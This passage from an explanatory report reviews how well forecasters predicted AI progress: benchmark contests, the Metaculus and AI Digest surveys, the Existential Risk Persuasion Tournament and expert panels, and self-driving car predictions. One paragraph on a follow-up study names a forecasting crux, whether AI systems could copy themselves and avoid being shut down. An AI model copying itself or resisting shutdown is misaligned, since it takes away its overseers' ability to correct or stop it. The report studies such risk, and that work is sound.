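The size of the miss also depended partly on timing. Google published the record score, from its language model Minerva, one day before the deadline. Until then the best published score was about 7 percent, so if Steinhardt had set the deadline two days earlier, the same forecast would have looked too optimistic. The exact gap of 38 points therefore shouldn't be given much weight. But the forecasters were still too confident, since they had treated any score above 20 percent as extremely unlikely.

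### Why the first forecasts missed

Steinhardt offered only $5,000 in prizes per benchmark to cover all four years, or about $20 per person for each question, so the participants may not have tried very hard. But he had also paid about $2,500 to Samotsvety, a group of forecasters with a strong record and an interest in AI, to forecast the MATH score in 2026. They gave only about a one-in-four chance that it would be above 50.3 percent even by then.

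Hypermind's software may have made the intervals too narrow. A participant who commented on Steinhardt's *AI forecasting two years in* (2023) recalled that the site had capped the width of distributions, which "massively constrained some predictions". The participant also thought that the site's display of current scores had led uninformed forecasters to make lower predictions. Eli Lifland, who also took part, estimated about a 40 percent chance that his interval would have included the MMLU result if the interface had been less restrictive. He thought it would very probably have made no difference for MATH. Samotsvety's forecasts were also too low, although they were made without the cap.

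A better explanation for MATH is that scores on a new benchmark often jump, because hardly anyone has tried to do well on the test when the first score is published. Scores on the older language benchmark LAMBADA went from 7.3 percent to 49 percent within a year of its release, almost the same rise as on MATH. One example chosen with hindsight is weak evidence, since some new benchmarks presumably stay hard for years, but a forecaster who had looked up a dozen new benchmarks would have given a much wider distribution.

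"Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset" found that scores rose very slowly as models grew, and correctly concluded that real progress would need better methods. Those methods arrived within 18 months. Google trained Minerva on a large body of technical writing with the formulas left in, had it reason step by step, and took the most common answer from many attempts at each problem. The voting alone added almost 17 points. A forecaster who extended the trend in model size would have missed the gains from these methods.

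A forecaster can use patterns in past improvements without knowing anything about the technology. Erdil and Sevilla (2023), of the research group Epoch AI, fitted a statistical model to world records in speedrunning, the sport of finishing video games as fast as possible. The records improved in a regular pattern, and the model predicted new records better than a no-change forecast did. The same approach also beat the no-change forecast on machine-learning benchmarks.

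### The second year

In July 2022 Steinhardt published his own forecasts for June 2023, with his reasoning. The same questions were also open on Metaculus, a website that combines forecasts from a large community, and Hypermind's contest continued.

| Median forecast for June 2023 | MATH | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| Hypermind | 64.1% | 72.5% |
| Metaculus | 74% | close to Steinhardt's |
| Steinhardt | 73% | 82% |
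| Result | 69.6% | 86.4% |

The MATH result fell at the 41st percentile of Steinhardt's distribution and the MMLU result at the 66th, both comfortably near the middle. He judged that Metaculus had done slightly better than he had. Hypermind's forecasters did well on MATH, but the MMLU result again fell far outside their range. They had less excuse than in 2021, because their forecasts closed four weeks after Steinhardt had publicly said that their MMLU median looked too low. (Forecasters in a large tournament that year, the subject of the next section, gave predictions for the same tests.)

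Steinhardt was both a contestant and the judge, which he admitted was a bit awkward, but the winning scores came from published papers and were not in doubt. It matters more that there were only two results and that both depended on GPT-4. He had also moved his MATH forecast toward that of Metaculus, so the two successes were not independent.

His method is still worth describing, because it took his research group only an hour. As Steinhardt's *Forecasting ML benchmarks in 2023* sets out, they approached the MATH score from several directions:

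- **Trend.** The score had risen by about 2.9 points a month since March 2021. Another year at that rate would give 85 percent.
- **Other benchmarks.** Scores usually jump and then slow down. If progress continued at 60 percent of its earlier pace, the score would be 71 percent.
- **Sources of improvement.** A better way of choosing among answers might add 8 points and perhaps as many as 25, more training about 5, better step-by-step reasoning 3 to 5, and a better-trained base model 4. Assuming that a large company tried, the group's median gain was 21 points, which also gives 71 percent.
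- **No progress.** Companies had published about 1.7 leading language models a year. After allowing for papers aimed at mathematics, Steinhardt saw a 12 percent chance that the score would hardly move.

He then raised the result a little because he had underestimated progress before. The second and third estimates agreed partly by luck, but a forecaster who has several estimates can use the differences between them to judge roughly how wide the distribution should be.

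Hypermind's median forecast for the best MMLU score in mid-2023 was too low, at 72.5 percent. Companies could probably have exceeded it by combining methods they already knew. The best score in mid-2022 was 67.5 percent, by DeepMind's Chinchilla, but on the 19 science and mathematics subjects Minerva scored 75.0 percent and Chinchilla only 54.9 percent. A system that matched the better of the two models in every area would have scored about 74.2 percent overall.

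After the results came in, Steinhardt reviewed the reasoning behind his forecast as well as the numbers. He estimated that about 11 of the points gained on MATH came from GPT-4's larger size, better training and additional data, and about 8 from teaching it to write solutions in a clear step-by-step format. He had not considered the additional data. His most promising idea, a better way of choosing among answers, added about 10 points, but the researchers had trained that version on problems that the contest rules excluded. He had also forgotten that a new model can be worse in some respects, and GPT-4 had less specialized training in mathematics. Some of these errors cancelled each other out. His main lesson was to leave room for "other" sources of change, including ones that lower the score.

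By 2025 the best models scored above 97 percent on a 500-problem sample of the MATH benchmark. In 2021 Hypermind's forecasters had expected a score of 52 percent in 2025, and in July 2022 the median Metaculus forecast was 88 percent.

### The Metaculus tournament

Two language benchmarks are a narrow basis for judging forecasters. Open Philanthropy, the foundation that paid for Steinhardt's contest, also commissioned a Metaculus tournament that tested forecasters on a broader range of questions. Prieto (2023), in *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, analyzed the 69 of 111 questions that had clear answers by June 2023. These covered benchmark scores, computing, the number of research papers and economic indicators such as the value of technology companies.

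Prieto looked at where each result fell in the predicted distribution. If forecasts are unbiased, about a tenth of results should fall in each tenth of the distribution. Results across all 69 questions were spread evenly, so there was no sign of bias overall, but errors in opposite directions had offset each other. Forecasters underestimated progress on benchmarks and overestimated growth in computing and in publications. They also slightly overestimated the economic indicators, but that difference could be due to chance.

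Prieto was wary of reading these results as evidence that AI improves faster than people expect while its effects on the world arrive more slowly. The biggest forecasting errors on computing came from a temporary rise in the price of graphics processors, which he attributed to the pandemic and cryptocurrency mining. Other questions concerned supercomputers used mostly for scientific simulations, or the number of new papers in a six-month period, which depends on conference deadlines. Most of the questions also resolved before or soon after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4. The result for benchmarks is firmer, and Prieto was about 80 percent confident that it reflected a real bias up to that point. He expected forecasters to have corrected some of it since.

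The forecasts were modestly accurate. About 70 percent did better than treating every value in the allowed range as equally likely. Peter Mühlbacher of Metaculus replied that this standard is harder to meet than it sounds, because even a forecast that gave the correct probabilities for the sum of two dice would meet it only two times in three. He also pointed out that many of the questions had closed more than a year before the answer was known, which is unusual for Metaculus.

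### The AI Digest survey for 2025

At the end of 2024, AI Digest, a website that explains AI developments, and researchers from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, surveyed people about the coming year. In *AI 2025 Forecasts*, Binksmith, Dean and Lifland (2025) report that they recruited the 421 respondents mainly through social media, a mailing list and their own networks. Half of the respondents expected machines to outperform people at every cognitive task by 2030. Researchers in the 2023 survey had given a date of 2047 for HLMI, which also includes physical work.

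Epoch AI published the results with the organizers in early 2026. These were the forecasts for the best score by the end of 2025:

| Benchmark | What it tests | Starting score | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | Machine-learning research problems (1 = an expert's solution) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified | Fixing faults in real software | 55.0% | 88% | 80.9% |
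| Cybench | Professional hacking contests | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld | Simple computer tasks | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | Very hard mathematics with checkable answers | 2.0% | 40% | 40.7% |

These forecasts were far better than those from 2022. All five predicted large gains, and two were almost exact. Among respondents who gave 80 percent intervals, an average of 81 percent had intervals that contained the outcome, ranging from 70 percent for Cybench to 87 percent for SWE-bench Verified. That is close to perfect calibration, although five related outcomes from one year are limited evidence.

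The accurate FrontierMath forecast of 40 percent is less impressive than it looks, because it pooled two groups that erred in opposite directions. While the survey was open, OpenAI announced o3, a reasoning model that raised the best score from 2 to about 24 percent. People who answered before the announcement gave a median forecast of less than 24 percent for the end of 2025, which was out of date before the year began. People who answered afterward overreacted slightly, and their median was about 10 points too high.

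Cybench shows a plainer problem. The organizers told respondents that the best score was 35 percent, unaware that the US government's AI Safety Institute had already measured 45 percent for OpenAI's o1. Some respondents also thought that companies would hesitate to publish high scores on a hacking test. On SWE-bench Verified, several expected the score to rise quickly toward a ceiling of about 90 percent, as scores on popular benchmarks often do, and this time it stopped short. OSWorld is harder to interpret, because its maintainers changed most of the tasks in July 2025. (What scores on any of these tests fail to measure is a matter for a later section.)

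The respondents did worse on deployment. They expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have a combined annualized revenue (one month's revenue times twelve) of $16 billion by the end of 2025, but it was $30.4 billion. Part of the error came from another outdated starting figure. The survey gave current revenue as $4.7 billion, but Epoch AI's later estimate for the end of 2024 was $6.4 billion. The same growth rate applied to the higher figure would have produced a forecast of about $21.8 billion, which removes about 40 percent of the shortfall. The rest came from underestimating growth, since revenue grew about 4.8-fold and respondents had expected 3.4-fold.

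They also expected 2 percent of Americans to name technology as the country's most important problem, but only about 0.6 percent did. So even this enthusiastic group underestimated AI revenue, and it overestimated how much the public would worry about AI. The revenue result goes against the pattern Prieto found, in which forecasters were too cautious about benchmarks and slightly too optimistic about economic indicators.

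Respondents also forecast whether OpenAI would raise its own ratings of how dangerous its models could be. They gave a 60 percent chance for cybersecurity, 65 percent for the ability to act autonomously, and 30 percent for help with chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. Epoch AI counts all three as having happened, which gives a Brier score of 0.26, about the same as answering 50 percent each time. The weapons result is debatable, since OpenAI had changed its rating system in April and the organizers had at first planned not to score that question. Without it, the score is 0.14.

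### Early evidence from 2026

The AI Futures Project and AI Digest repeated the survey in January 2026 (AI Futures Project, *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*). Its questions run to the end of December, so there are no final results yet, but some forecasters have scored their own predictions early. Cotra, who came third in the 2025 survey, wrote on Planned Obsolescence in January that her 2025 forecasts had been too high on almost every benchmark and much too low on revenue.

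For 2026, Cotra came close to simply extrapolating the trend. The best model then had a time horizon of about five hours, and the doubling rate since 2019 implied somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of the year. She chose 24 hours because the recent trend might be faster. Within weeks, METR estimated about 12 hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The 95 percent interval was wide, from 5 to 66 hours, partly because METR was running out of tasks long enough to test such a model. Cotra nevertheless concluded in a second post on Planned Obsolescence (2026) that her forecast was much too conservative, and guessed that the true figure would pass 100 hours by December. The AI Futures Project's staff are known for expecting fast progress, but their *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) likewise reported that AI coding agents had improved faster than they expected.

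In August, Cotra reviewed ten other predictions in *Hurtling through 2026* (Planned Obsolescence, 2026). She had given five tasks about an 80 percent chance of being within AI's reach by the end of the year, and five harder ones about 20 percent. Several AI systems had already earned perfect scores at the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad, and a model had finished a Pokémon game without special training. No AI had organized a wedding, and it was doubtful whether one could organize a child's birthday party. She judged that milestones were arriving 30 to 50 percent faster than she had predicted, with mathematics furthest ahead. Her verdicts are rough because she relied heavily on AI models to reach them and had picked tasks that were easy to specify, which tend to suit AI.

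### Learning, or different forecasters

Forecasters missed the MATH score by 38 points in 2022 and the FrontierMath score by less than one point in 2025. The improvement may reflect a change in who was forecasting rather than learning. Steinhardt's contest drew on professional forecasters who mostly worked on other subjects, while AI Digest's respondents followed AI closely, and 73 percent of them reported some professional or academic experience in the field. If those respondents already expected fast progress, they would have looked well calibrated in any period when progress was fast.

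In the survey, respondents who expected human-level machines by 2030 made more aggressive benchmark forecasts than the others, but they were no more accurate. Those who expected such machines later did slightly better, though the difference could easily be due to chance. However, nine in ten respondents expected such machines by 2040, so the comparison includes hardly anyone who would count as a sceptic among AI researchers generally.

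Steinhardt is the clearest case of a forecaster learning, because his forecasts from 2021 and 2022 can be compared. In 2021 he thought a score of 50 percent on MATH by 2025 was barely plausible, but a year later his forecasts were close on both MATH and MMLU. Some of the improvement came from having seen Minerva, but he also changed his method and deliberately corrected for his earlier error. Having been surprised before was evidently not enough to improve a forecast, since Hypermind's forecasters had also seen Minerva and still missed MMLU for a second time.

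Cotra's record suggests that enthusiasts do not always err in the same direction either. Her forecasts were too high on benchmarks in 2025 and too low on software tasks a year later, though she used much the same approach. The accuracy of a one-year forecast depends a good deal on whether a jump like Minerva or o3 comes before or after the deadline.

A group that expects slower AI progress gave similar forecasts in spring 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) surveyed a panel whose median expert expects AI to outdo strong professionals at nearly all non-physical work by 2050, assuming that it happens this century. Between 20 April and 11 May, the institute asked the panel how long a task AI would be able to complete with 80 percent reliability by the end of the year. The best model when the survey opened managed 1.5 hours.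 The median answers were 3.4 hours from experts, 3.5 from superforecasters (generalists with a proven record of accuracy) and 3 from members of the public. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR reported 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

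## Superforecasters and specialists in the 2022 tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute compared superforecasters with specialists in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. From June to October 2022, 169 people forecast threats to humanity from AI, climate change, nuclear war and disease, and tried to persuade each other. They made their last revisions on 31 October, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Many of the questions concern 2050 or 2100, but enough have been resolved to show which group predicted AI progress more accurately, and whether either group did better than a simple rule.

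### How the tournament worked

The institute's full report lists 89 superforecasters and 80 experts. A post on AI timelines by Rose Hadshar and the institute swaps these numbers, which must be a mistake, since 88 superforecasters answered the question about extinction from AI.

The experts typically worked on these threats at universities, research laboratories or think tanks. The Forecasting Research Institute counted people as domain experts only on questions about their own subject, so there were few AI specialists. Nine of them gave a date for advanced AI, compared with more than 30 superforecasters. Readers who commented on the institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* (2023) cited the report's finding that about 42 percent of experts, but only 9 percent of superforecasters, had attended a meetup for effective altruism, a movement in which worry about AI is common. They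 also cited its dropout rates, which were 51 percent for experts and 19 percent for superforecasters.

According to Clancy's *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), participants first forecast alone. Superforecasters then discussed the questions with other superforecasters, and experts with other experts. Next, the organizers merged each group of superforecasters with a group of experts for further debate. Finally, everyone saw the forecasts and reasoning of other groups. Participants could revise their forecasts at every stage after the first, and they typically spent dozens of hours on the process.

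The institute promised prizes for accuracy on questions about 2024 and 2030. It could not reward forecasts about 2100 this way, so it also paid people for predicting what other participants would forecast and for writing persuasive explanations. But someone could predict the other participants' forecasts well even if those forecasts were all wrong.

The participants debated 59 questions, many of which covered several dates. The institute later counted 172 questions, apparently treating each date as a separate question. By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 had known answers.

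### Forecasts of AI and climate technology

The institute gave the main results in *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* (2025). These are the probabilities that each group had assigned to what then happened in AI:

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (contest mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
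| Score reached on MMLU (knowledge of 57 subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

For a test score, the probability presumably covers the score AI systems reached and any higher score. All six of these figures are below 50 percent, so both groups underestimated the score on every test. If the three tests were independent, unbiased forecasts would all be at or below 20.1 percent less than 1 percent of the time, and at or below 43.5 percent about 8 percent of the time. The same language models raised the scores on all three tests, so the evidence of bias is weaker than these calculations imply. It is still clearly stronger for the superforecasters, and the experts' forecast for QuALITY was close to the actual score.

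The experts gave the Olympiad result nearly four times the probability that the superforecasters did, but both groups thought it very unlikely, so the experts' Brier score was only slightly better (0.84 against 0.95). Both groups had less excuse for their MATH forecasts than the forecasters in Steinhardt's 2021 contest, because they could revise their answers for four months after Minerva's result came out.

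Each team summarized its arguments, and the summaries suggest where the low forecasts came from. One team attributed its main disagreement about advanced AI to "projecting from very recent trends compared to taking the long view". Some members expected rapid growth based on the models of the previous year or two, while others recalled about 75 years of failed optimistic predictions. Both sides assumed continuity, but with different periods of the past. Another team conceded that most of its members "might drastically underestimate the near-future advances of AI".

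On climate technology, both groups expected too much:

| Outcome in 2024 | Superforecasters' median | Domain experts' median | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity, per kilogram | $4.50 | $3.50 | $7.50 |
| Carbon dioxide captured directly from the air, million tonnes a year | 0.32 | 0.60 | 0.01 |

The specialists expected faster progress than the superforecasters did in both AI and climate technology, which made them more accurate about AI but less accurate about hydrogen and carbon capture. Their greater accuracy on AI may therefore come partly from a tendency to expect rapid progress in their own field, and not only from knowing more about AI.

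Across all resolved questions, the superforecasters and the domain experts were about equally accurate. The most and least accurate groups of participants were only 0.18 standard deviations apart, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The superforecasters and experts both did far better than a sample of educated members of the public, whose typical score would have ranked at about the 3rd percentile of the tournament.

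### People against simple rules

The institute also tested two simple rules on the same questions, a no-change forecast and a trend forecast. Individual superforecasters and experts failed to beat either. The median of all participants' forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual. There was weak evidence that the median beat the no-change rule, but it did not beat the trend rule.

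Taking the median of many forecasts removes much of the error that comes from some people guessing too high and others too low. It cannot remove an error that most forecasters share, such as underestimating AI progress.

The simple rules did well partly because many questions asked about unlikely events, such as the use of a dangerous weapon, that did not happen. Suppose there are 20 independent events, each with a 2 percent chance. A perfectly calibrated forecaster gives each event 2 percent, while a no-change rule gives each one zero. There is a 67 percent chance that none of the events happens, in which case the rule gets a perfect Brier score of 0 and the forecaster gets 0.0004. If exactly one happens, the rule scores 0.05 and the forecaster about 0.048. The forecaster does better on average over many such sets, but usually loses narrowly to the rule in any one set.

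Other questions concerned quantities that hardly changed. Direct air capture plants worldwide captured about 10,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide in 2022, and a forecast of no change for 2024 would have been almost exactly right. The participants expected a 30-fold or 60-fold rise, probably because they had announced projects in mind.

If scored only on the AI questions, the no-change rule would have done badly. It would have predicted that the best MATH score would stay at Minerva's level, which GPT-4 passed by 19 points within a year. It would have given AI no chance of an Olympiad gold, a worse forecast than 2.3 percent. The rules did well overall because most things the questions covered stayed the same, and AI benchmarks were only a small part of the set.

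### Short-run accuracy and long-run risk

The tournament's organizers hoped that accuracy on the short-term questions would help show whose forecasts to trust on the long-range ones, where the groups disagreed widely. The median domain expert gave a 20 percent chance that a catastrophe would kill at least a tenth of humanity within a five-year period by 2100, and a 6 percent chance of human extinction by then. The median superforecaster gave 9 percent and 1 percent. The two groups disagreed most about AI. Few participants changed their minds during four months of debate, although they were offered money for persuading others.

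The institute found almost no correlation between participants' short-run accuracy and their estimates of any long-run risk. This is partly because a score based on 38 questions depends a good deal on luck, which makes any real correlation look weaker. A person's accuracy about hydrogen prices may also reveal little about their judgment of AI.

The two sides also did not disagree very sharply on the early questions. *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines* notes that participants agreed much more about near-term AI outcomes than about AI risk. Someone can expect rapid progress on benchmarks and still think extinction very unlikely, because extinction also depends on what AI systems would try to do and how well society would respond.

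The Forecasting Research Institute's *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* describes a follow-up study from April and May 2023. The study brought together 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 skeptics, nine of them superforecasters, for eight weeks of reading, calls and online debate. The median skeptic's estimate of the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 rose from 0.1 to 0.12 percent. The median estimate among the worried participants fell from 25 to 20 percent, though several attributed the change to the growing attention that policymakers and the public were paying to AI risk.

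The organizers asked both sides to look for questions that would be answered by 2030 and would change their minds. One of the best was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI systems could copy themselves and avoid being shut down. The institute calculated that learning the answer would, on average, shrink the gap between the two sides from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5, or by about 5 percent.

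Both the worried group and the skeptics thought it about 90 percent likely that AI would outperform people in nearly all economically important cognitive work by 2100. They differed over what would follow. The worried group's median date for AI displacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, while the skeptics' was 2450. The institute found that the skeptics relied on an assumption that the world usually changes slowly. This assumption is about society, so a forecaster can hold it and still predict AI's test scores accurately.

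Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, suggest that participants looked for evidence to confirm their existing views, and did so more freely when no result could embarrass them by proving them wrong. As evidence, they point out that the people most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the long run but not for the short run. That pattern also fits a sincere belief that the danger lies in systems that do not exist yet. Their stronger evidence is that these participants overestimated how worried other people were about AI in the long run.

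People who gave high estimates of the risk from AI also tended to give high estimates for engineered diseases and nuclear weapons. This suggests that many of the forecasts reflect a general view of how fragile the world is, which 38 short-run questions could do little to test.

### How far the two groups have moved

In a 2025 study of AI help with biology, the institute asked 46 biosecurity and biology experts and 22 superforecasters about the risk of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people. The median expert put the risk at 0.3 percent a year, rising to 1.5 percent if AI matched a team of leading virologists on a test of practical laboratory problems. Most participants did not expect AI to do so until after 2030, but the test's developers found that OpenAI's o3 model had done it by April 2025. This was another underestimate of capability by both groups, although a test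 of laboratory knowledge does not show that a novice could make a virus with AI help.

Also in 2025, the institute launched the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which will question AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public over three years. Following the same people lets researchers distinguish changes in opinion from changes in the mix of respondents. The panelists' answers still need careful reading. After publishing *Introducing LEAP*, the institute corrected its description of a question that asked them to predict what other people would conclude.

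The panel has twice rated AI's likely impact by 2040, in the summer of 2025 and again in April and May 2026. It used a scale on which 7 is the technology of a decade, such as credit cards, 8 is the technology of a century, such as electricity, and 9 is the technology of a millennium, such as agriculture. These are the average ratings from people who answered both times:

| Group | Summer 2025 | Spring 2026 | Change |
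|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 | +0.20 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 | +0.39 |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 | +0.07 |

The superforecasters moved about twice as far as the experts, which roughly halved the gap between them, from 0.36 to 0.17. In 2025 they most often chose "technology of the decade" as the most likely outcome, and nine months later they most often chose "technology of the century". Although the average shifted, 74 percent of participants stayed within one point of their earlier rating, and 11 percent lowered it by more than one point.

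Forecasts of advanced AI also suggest that superforecasters moved further, but the comparison is looser because the definitions differed. In the 2022 tournament, the superforecasters' median date was 2060, 14 years later than the AI specialists' 2046. The system had to pass a long conversational test, answer questions in many fields, solve programming problems and learn an old Atari game. In the spring 2026 survey, which defined general AI by professional work, the Forecasting Research Institute found a median date of 2047 among superforecasters, three years earlier than the experts' 2050.

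The 2026 dates assume that general AI arrives before 2100, which the median member of each group thought 80 percent likely. Without that assumption, the chance of general AI by 2050 is roughly 40 percent for the experts (half of 80) and slightly higher for the superforecasters. In 2022, five AI specialists put the chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would say by 2050 that general AI existed at 46 percent, and superforecasters put it at 20.5 percent. On this rough comparison, the superforecasters' estimate has about doubled, while the experts' has barely changed. Some of the difference may come from recruitment, since the tournament's experts included many effective altruists and the later panel drew on a wider range of specialists.

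Neither group has updated its forecasts as far as the trend in AI systems' abilities implies. The median superforecaster on the panel expected AI to complete eight-hour software tasks with 80 percent reliability by 2028, the median expert by 2030 and the median member of the public by 2037. If the length of task that AI can complete with 80 percent reliability doubles every seven months, as the length at 50 percent reliability has, extrapolating from the best model at the start of the survey gives a date of about September 2027, and extrapolating from the Mythos preview gives early 2027.

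The panel also forecast when AI would beat superforecasters on ForecastBench, a test of forecasting skill. The median answers were 2028 from superforecasters, 2030 from experts and 2033 from the public, according to *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*, by Good Judgment, a company that employs superforecasters. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* had extended a straight line through earlier results and projected that AI would draw level in late 2026. In July 2026 the institute announced in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The superforecasters' score in that comparison was a statistical extrapolation from forecasts made in 2024, so the institute planned to test a new round of superforecasters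 that autumn.

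## Self-driving cars

Forecasts of AI benchmark scores were often too low, but between 2016 and 2019, carmakers, a ride-hailing company and the British government were far too optimistic in their predictions about self-driving cars. The dates they gave have all passed.

The predictions covered two products, which the industry defines by level of automation. A car with full automation ("level 5") can drive anywhere and in any conditions that a person can. A car with high automation ("level 4") needs no human driver but works only under certain conditions, such as on the mapped streets of one city.

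### Predictions and outcomes

| Who and when | Prediction | Outcome at the date |
|---|---|---|
| Ford, August 2016 | A driverless car for ride-hailing, in high volume, by 2021 | No such car |
| John Zimmer, Lyft, September 2016 | Most Lyft rides in self-driving cars by 2021, and all by 2026 | A small share at both dates |
| Elon Musk, Tesla, October 2016 | A car drives itself from Los Angeles to New York by the end of 2017 | No such drive |
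| General Motors (GM), November 2017 | A large driverless service in several big cities in 2019 | No service until 2022, in one city |
| British government, November 2017 | Cars without a human operator on British roads by 2021 | No public service; enabling law passed in 2024 |
| Elon Musk, Tesla, April 2019 | More than a million robotaxis in 2020 | None; a small service with staff in the cars began in 2025 |

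Musk predicted the cross-country drive more than once. According to Gizmodo, he tweeted in January 2016 that in about two years an owner in Los Angeles should be able to summon a car from New York. In October 2016, Fehrenbacher (2016) reported for Fortune that Musk expected a car to make the trip by the end of 2017 and said all the cars Tesla was then making were capable of level 5. In 2017 he still promised the drive by November or December, according to BGR's *Elon Musk Says A Model S Will Drive Itself*.

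Elon Musk made his robotaxi prediction at an event for investors, where he said he felt "very confident" (CBS News' *Elon Musk predicts Tesla will have "robotaxis" on the road next year*). Inverse's *Tesla Autonomy Day* reports that he expected the technology to be ready by mid-2020 and treated regulators' approval as a separate matter. The technology was not ready by then, so slow regulators cannot explain why the prediction failed.

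Zimmer wrote in *Lyft Co-Founder* that autonomous cars would provide most of Lyft's rides "across the country" within five years. Engadget's *Lyft expects self-driving cars to handle most rides in 5 years* (2016) reported that he expected them to provide all of its rides within ten. In 2021, the year by which he had predicted most rides would be autonomous, Lyft sold its self-driving division.

Ford's plan was narrower. Durbin (2016) reported in *Ford says it will have a fully autonomous car by 2021* that the car would have no steering wheel or pedals. But it would be a level 4 vehicle, and The Drive's *Ford Says It Will Have Fully Self-Driving Cars by 2021* explained that it would run only in areas the company had already mapped and approved. Ford still promised "high-volume" production in the press release that Electrek (2016) reprinted.

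GM's date was two years earlier than Ford's (Jenkins, 2017, *GM Wants to Bring an Uber-Like Self-Driving Car Service to Big Cities*). Dan Ammann, GM's president, stated more plainly than most forecasters do that he was extrapolating a trend. He told investors that the company would be ready in 2019 "if we continue on our current rate of change" (The Drive, *GM Wants to Launch a Full-Scale Autonomous Ride-Sharing Service in 2019*).

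The British target was partly an aspiration. Pinsent Masons' *Budget 2017* (2017) quotes the Budget paper as saying that the government "wants to see" driverless cars, and the practical step it announced was to let companies test them without a safety operator. Philip Hammond, the finance minister, accepted that some would call the plan bold (*UK budget aims for driverless cars by 2021* (2017)). At the time, Britain had trials in a few towns, and The Conversation (2017) criticised the government's transport policy as unclear.

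These six errors are related. GM was Lyft's partner, Zimmer cited Musk's plans in his essay, and the carmakers were competing with one another. Company leaders also had cars or shares to sell, so some of their confidence may have been salesmanship. But JASON and the Stanford panel had no such incentive, and they too thought self-driving cars were almost ready.

### Why prototypes misled people

Krisher (2016), in *Exec*, reported that by September 2016 Lyft and GM were testing cars in San Francisco and Phoenix, and Uber was starting to carry passengers around Pittsburgh. The public could see these cars handle ordinary traffic. A trained operator almost always sat behind the wheel, ready to take over, so a mistake that would have caused a crash usually caused only a brief interruption.

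A short ride shows less about a self-driving car's ability than about a human driver's. An examiner can pass a learner after less than an hour because people who drive competently can usually also work out what a police officer's wave means. Software that handles ordinary traffic may lack that understanding.

The National Science and Technology Council's 2016 White House report explained well why driving is hard to automate. Nobody has a concise description of driving, and obeying every traffic law is not enough, because a skilled driver will cross a double yellow line to avoid an accident. Such situations are rare, but a car must handle a great many of them without failure to be as safe as a person. Machine learning makes this harder because a system is more reliable in situations that resemble its training examples, and rare situations supply few of those.

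A prototype can complete most demonstration rides even if it can't handle rare situations. Suppose, for illustration, that there are 1,000 kinds of rare situation, and a car meets each kind once every 10 million miles on average. It then meets a rare situation about once every 10,000 miles. A prototype that crashed every time would still complete 99.8 percent of 20-mile demonstration rides. It would also have about a 76 percent chance of driving the 2,800 miles from Los Angeles to New York without crashing, so the trip that Musk promised would have been weak evidence that the car was safe.

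Google's cars had covered about 1.5 million miles by the spring of 2016. A fleet driving that far would not have encountered about 860 of the 1,000 kinds of rare situation. If engineers nevertheless improved the car until it handled 99 percent of its rare encounters, and each failure killed one person, it would cause one death per million miles, about a hundred times the rate for human drivers. To match human drivers, it would have to handle 9,999 of every 10,000 rare encounters.

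The recent rate of progress was a poor guide to future progress because engineers can improve a new system quickly by fixing its most common faults, but each later fix removes only a tiny part of the remaining risk. Ammann assumed in his forecast that the early rate would last.

### How many miles it takes to demonstrate safety

If a car has a probability p of a fatal crash in each mile, the probability that it drives n miles without one is (1 − p)ⁿ. For a car exactly as dangerous as American drivers, p is 1 in 100 million, or 10⁻⁸, by the National Science and Technology Council's figure. The distance at which a clean record would have only a 5 percent probability is therefore:

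(1 − 10⁻⁸)ⁿ = 0.05, so n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − 10⁻⁸) ≈ 300 million miles

A company whose self-driving cars travel 300 million miles without a death can say with 95 percent confidence that their death rate is no higher than that of human drivers. That is 200 times the distance Google's cars had covered by spring 2016. If one person dies, the required distance rises to about 474 million miles.

In *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report for the research organization RAND, Kalra and Paddock used a slightly higher death rate (1.09 per 100 million miles) and got 275 million miles. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need 12.5 years to cover that distance. Measuring the death rate to within 20 percent would take about 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years with the same fleet, because the researchers would have to observe 96 deaths.

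Injuries are much easier to study than deaths. Police reports record about 77 injuries for every 100 million miles, so about 4 million miles without one would be enough. In practice cars have accidents, which raises the figure, but a company can still learn about injuries long before it can learn about deaths.

The calculation assumes that the test miles resemble the miles the cars will later drive, and that the software stays the same. If engineers change the software every few weeks, it isn't clear how much the old miles count. The calculation also limits only what a company can prove. A regulator may let the company start without proof, so the calculation does not fully explain why the launches came late. Most of the companies were still struggling to make the cars work.

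### Argo, Cruise and Waymo

Ford and Volkswagen closed Argo AI, the company developing their self-driving system, in October 2022. Ford said that profitable, fully autonomous vehicles were a long way off and shifted its work to driver assistance.

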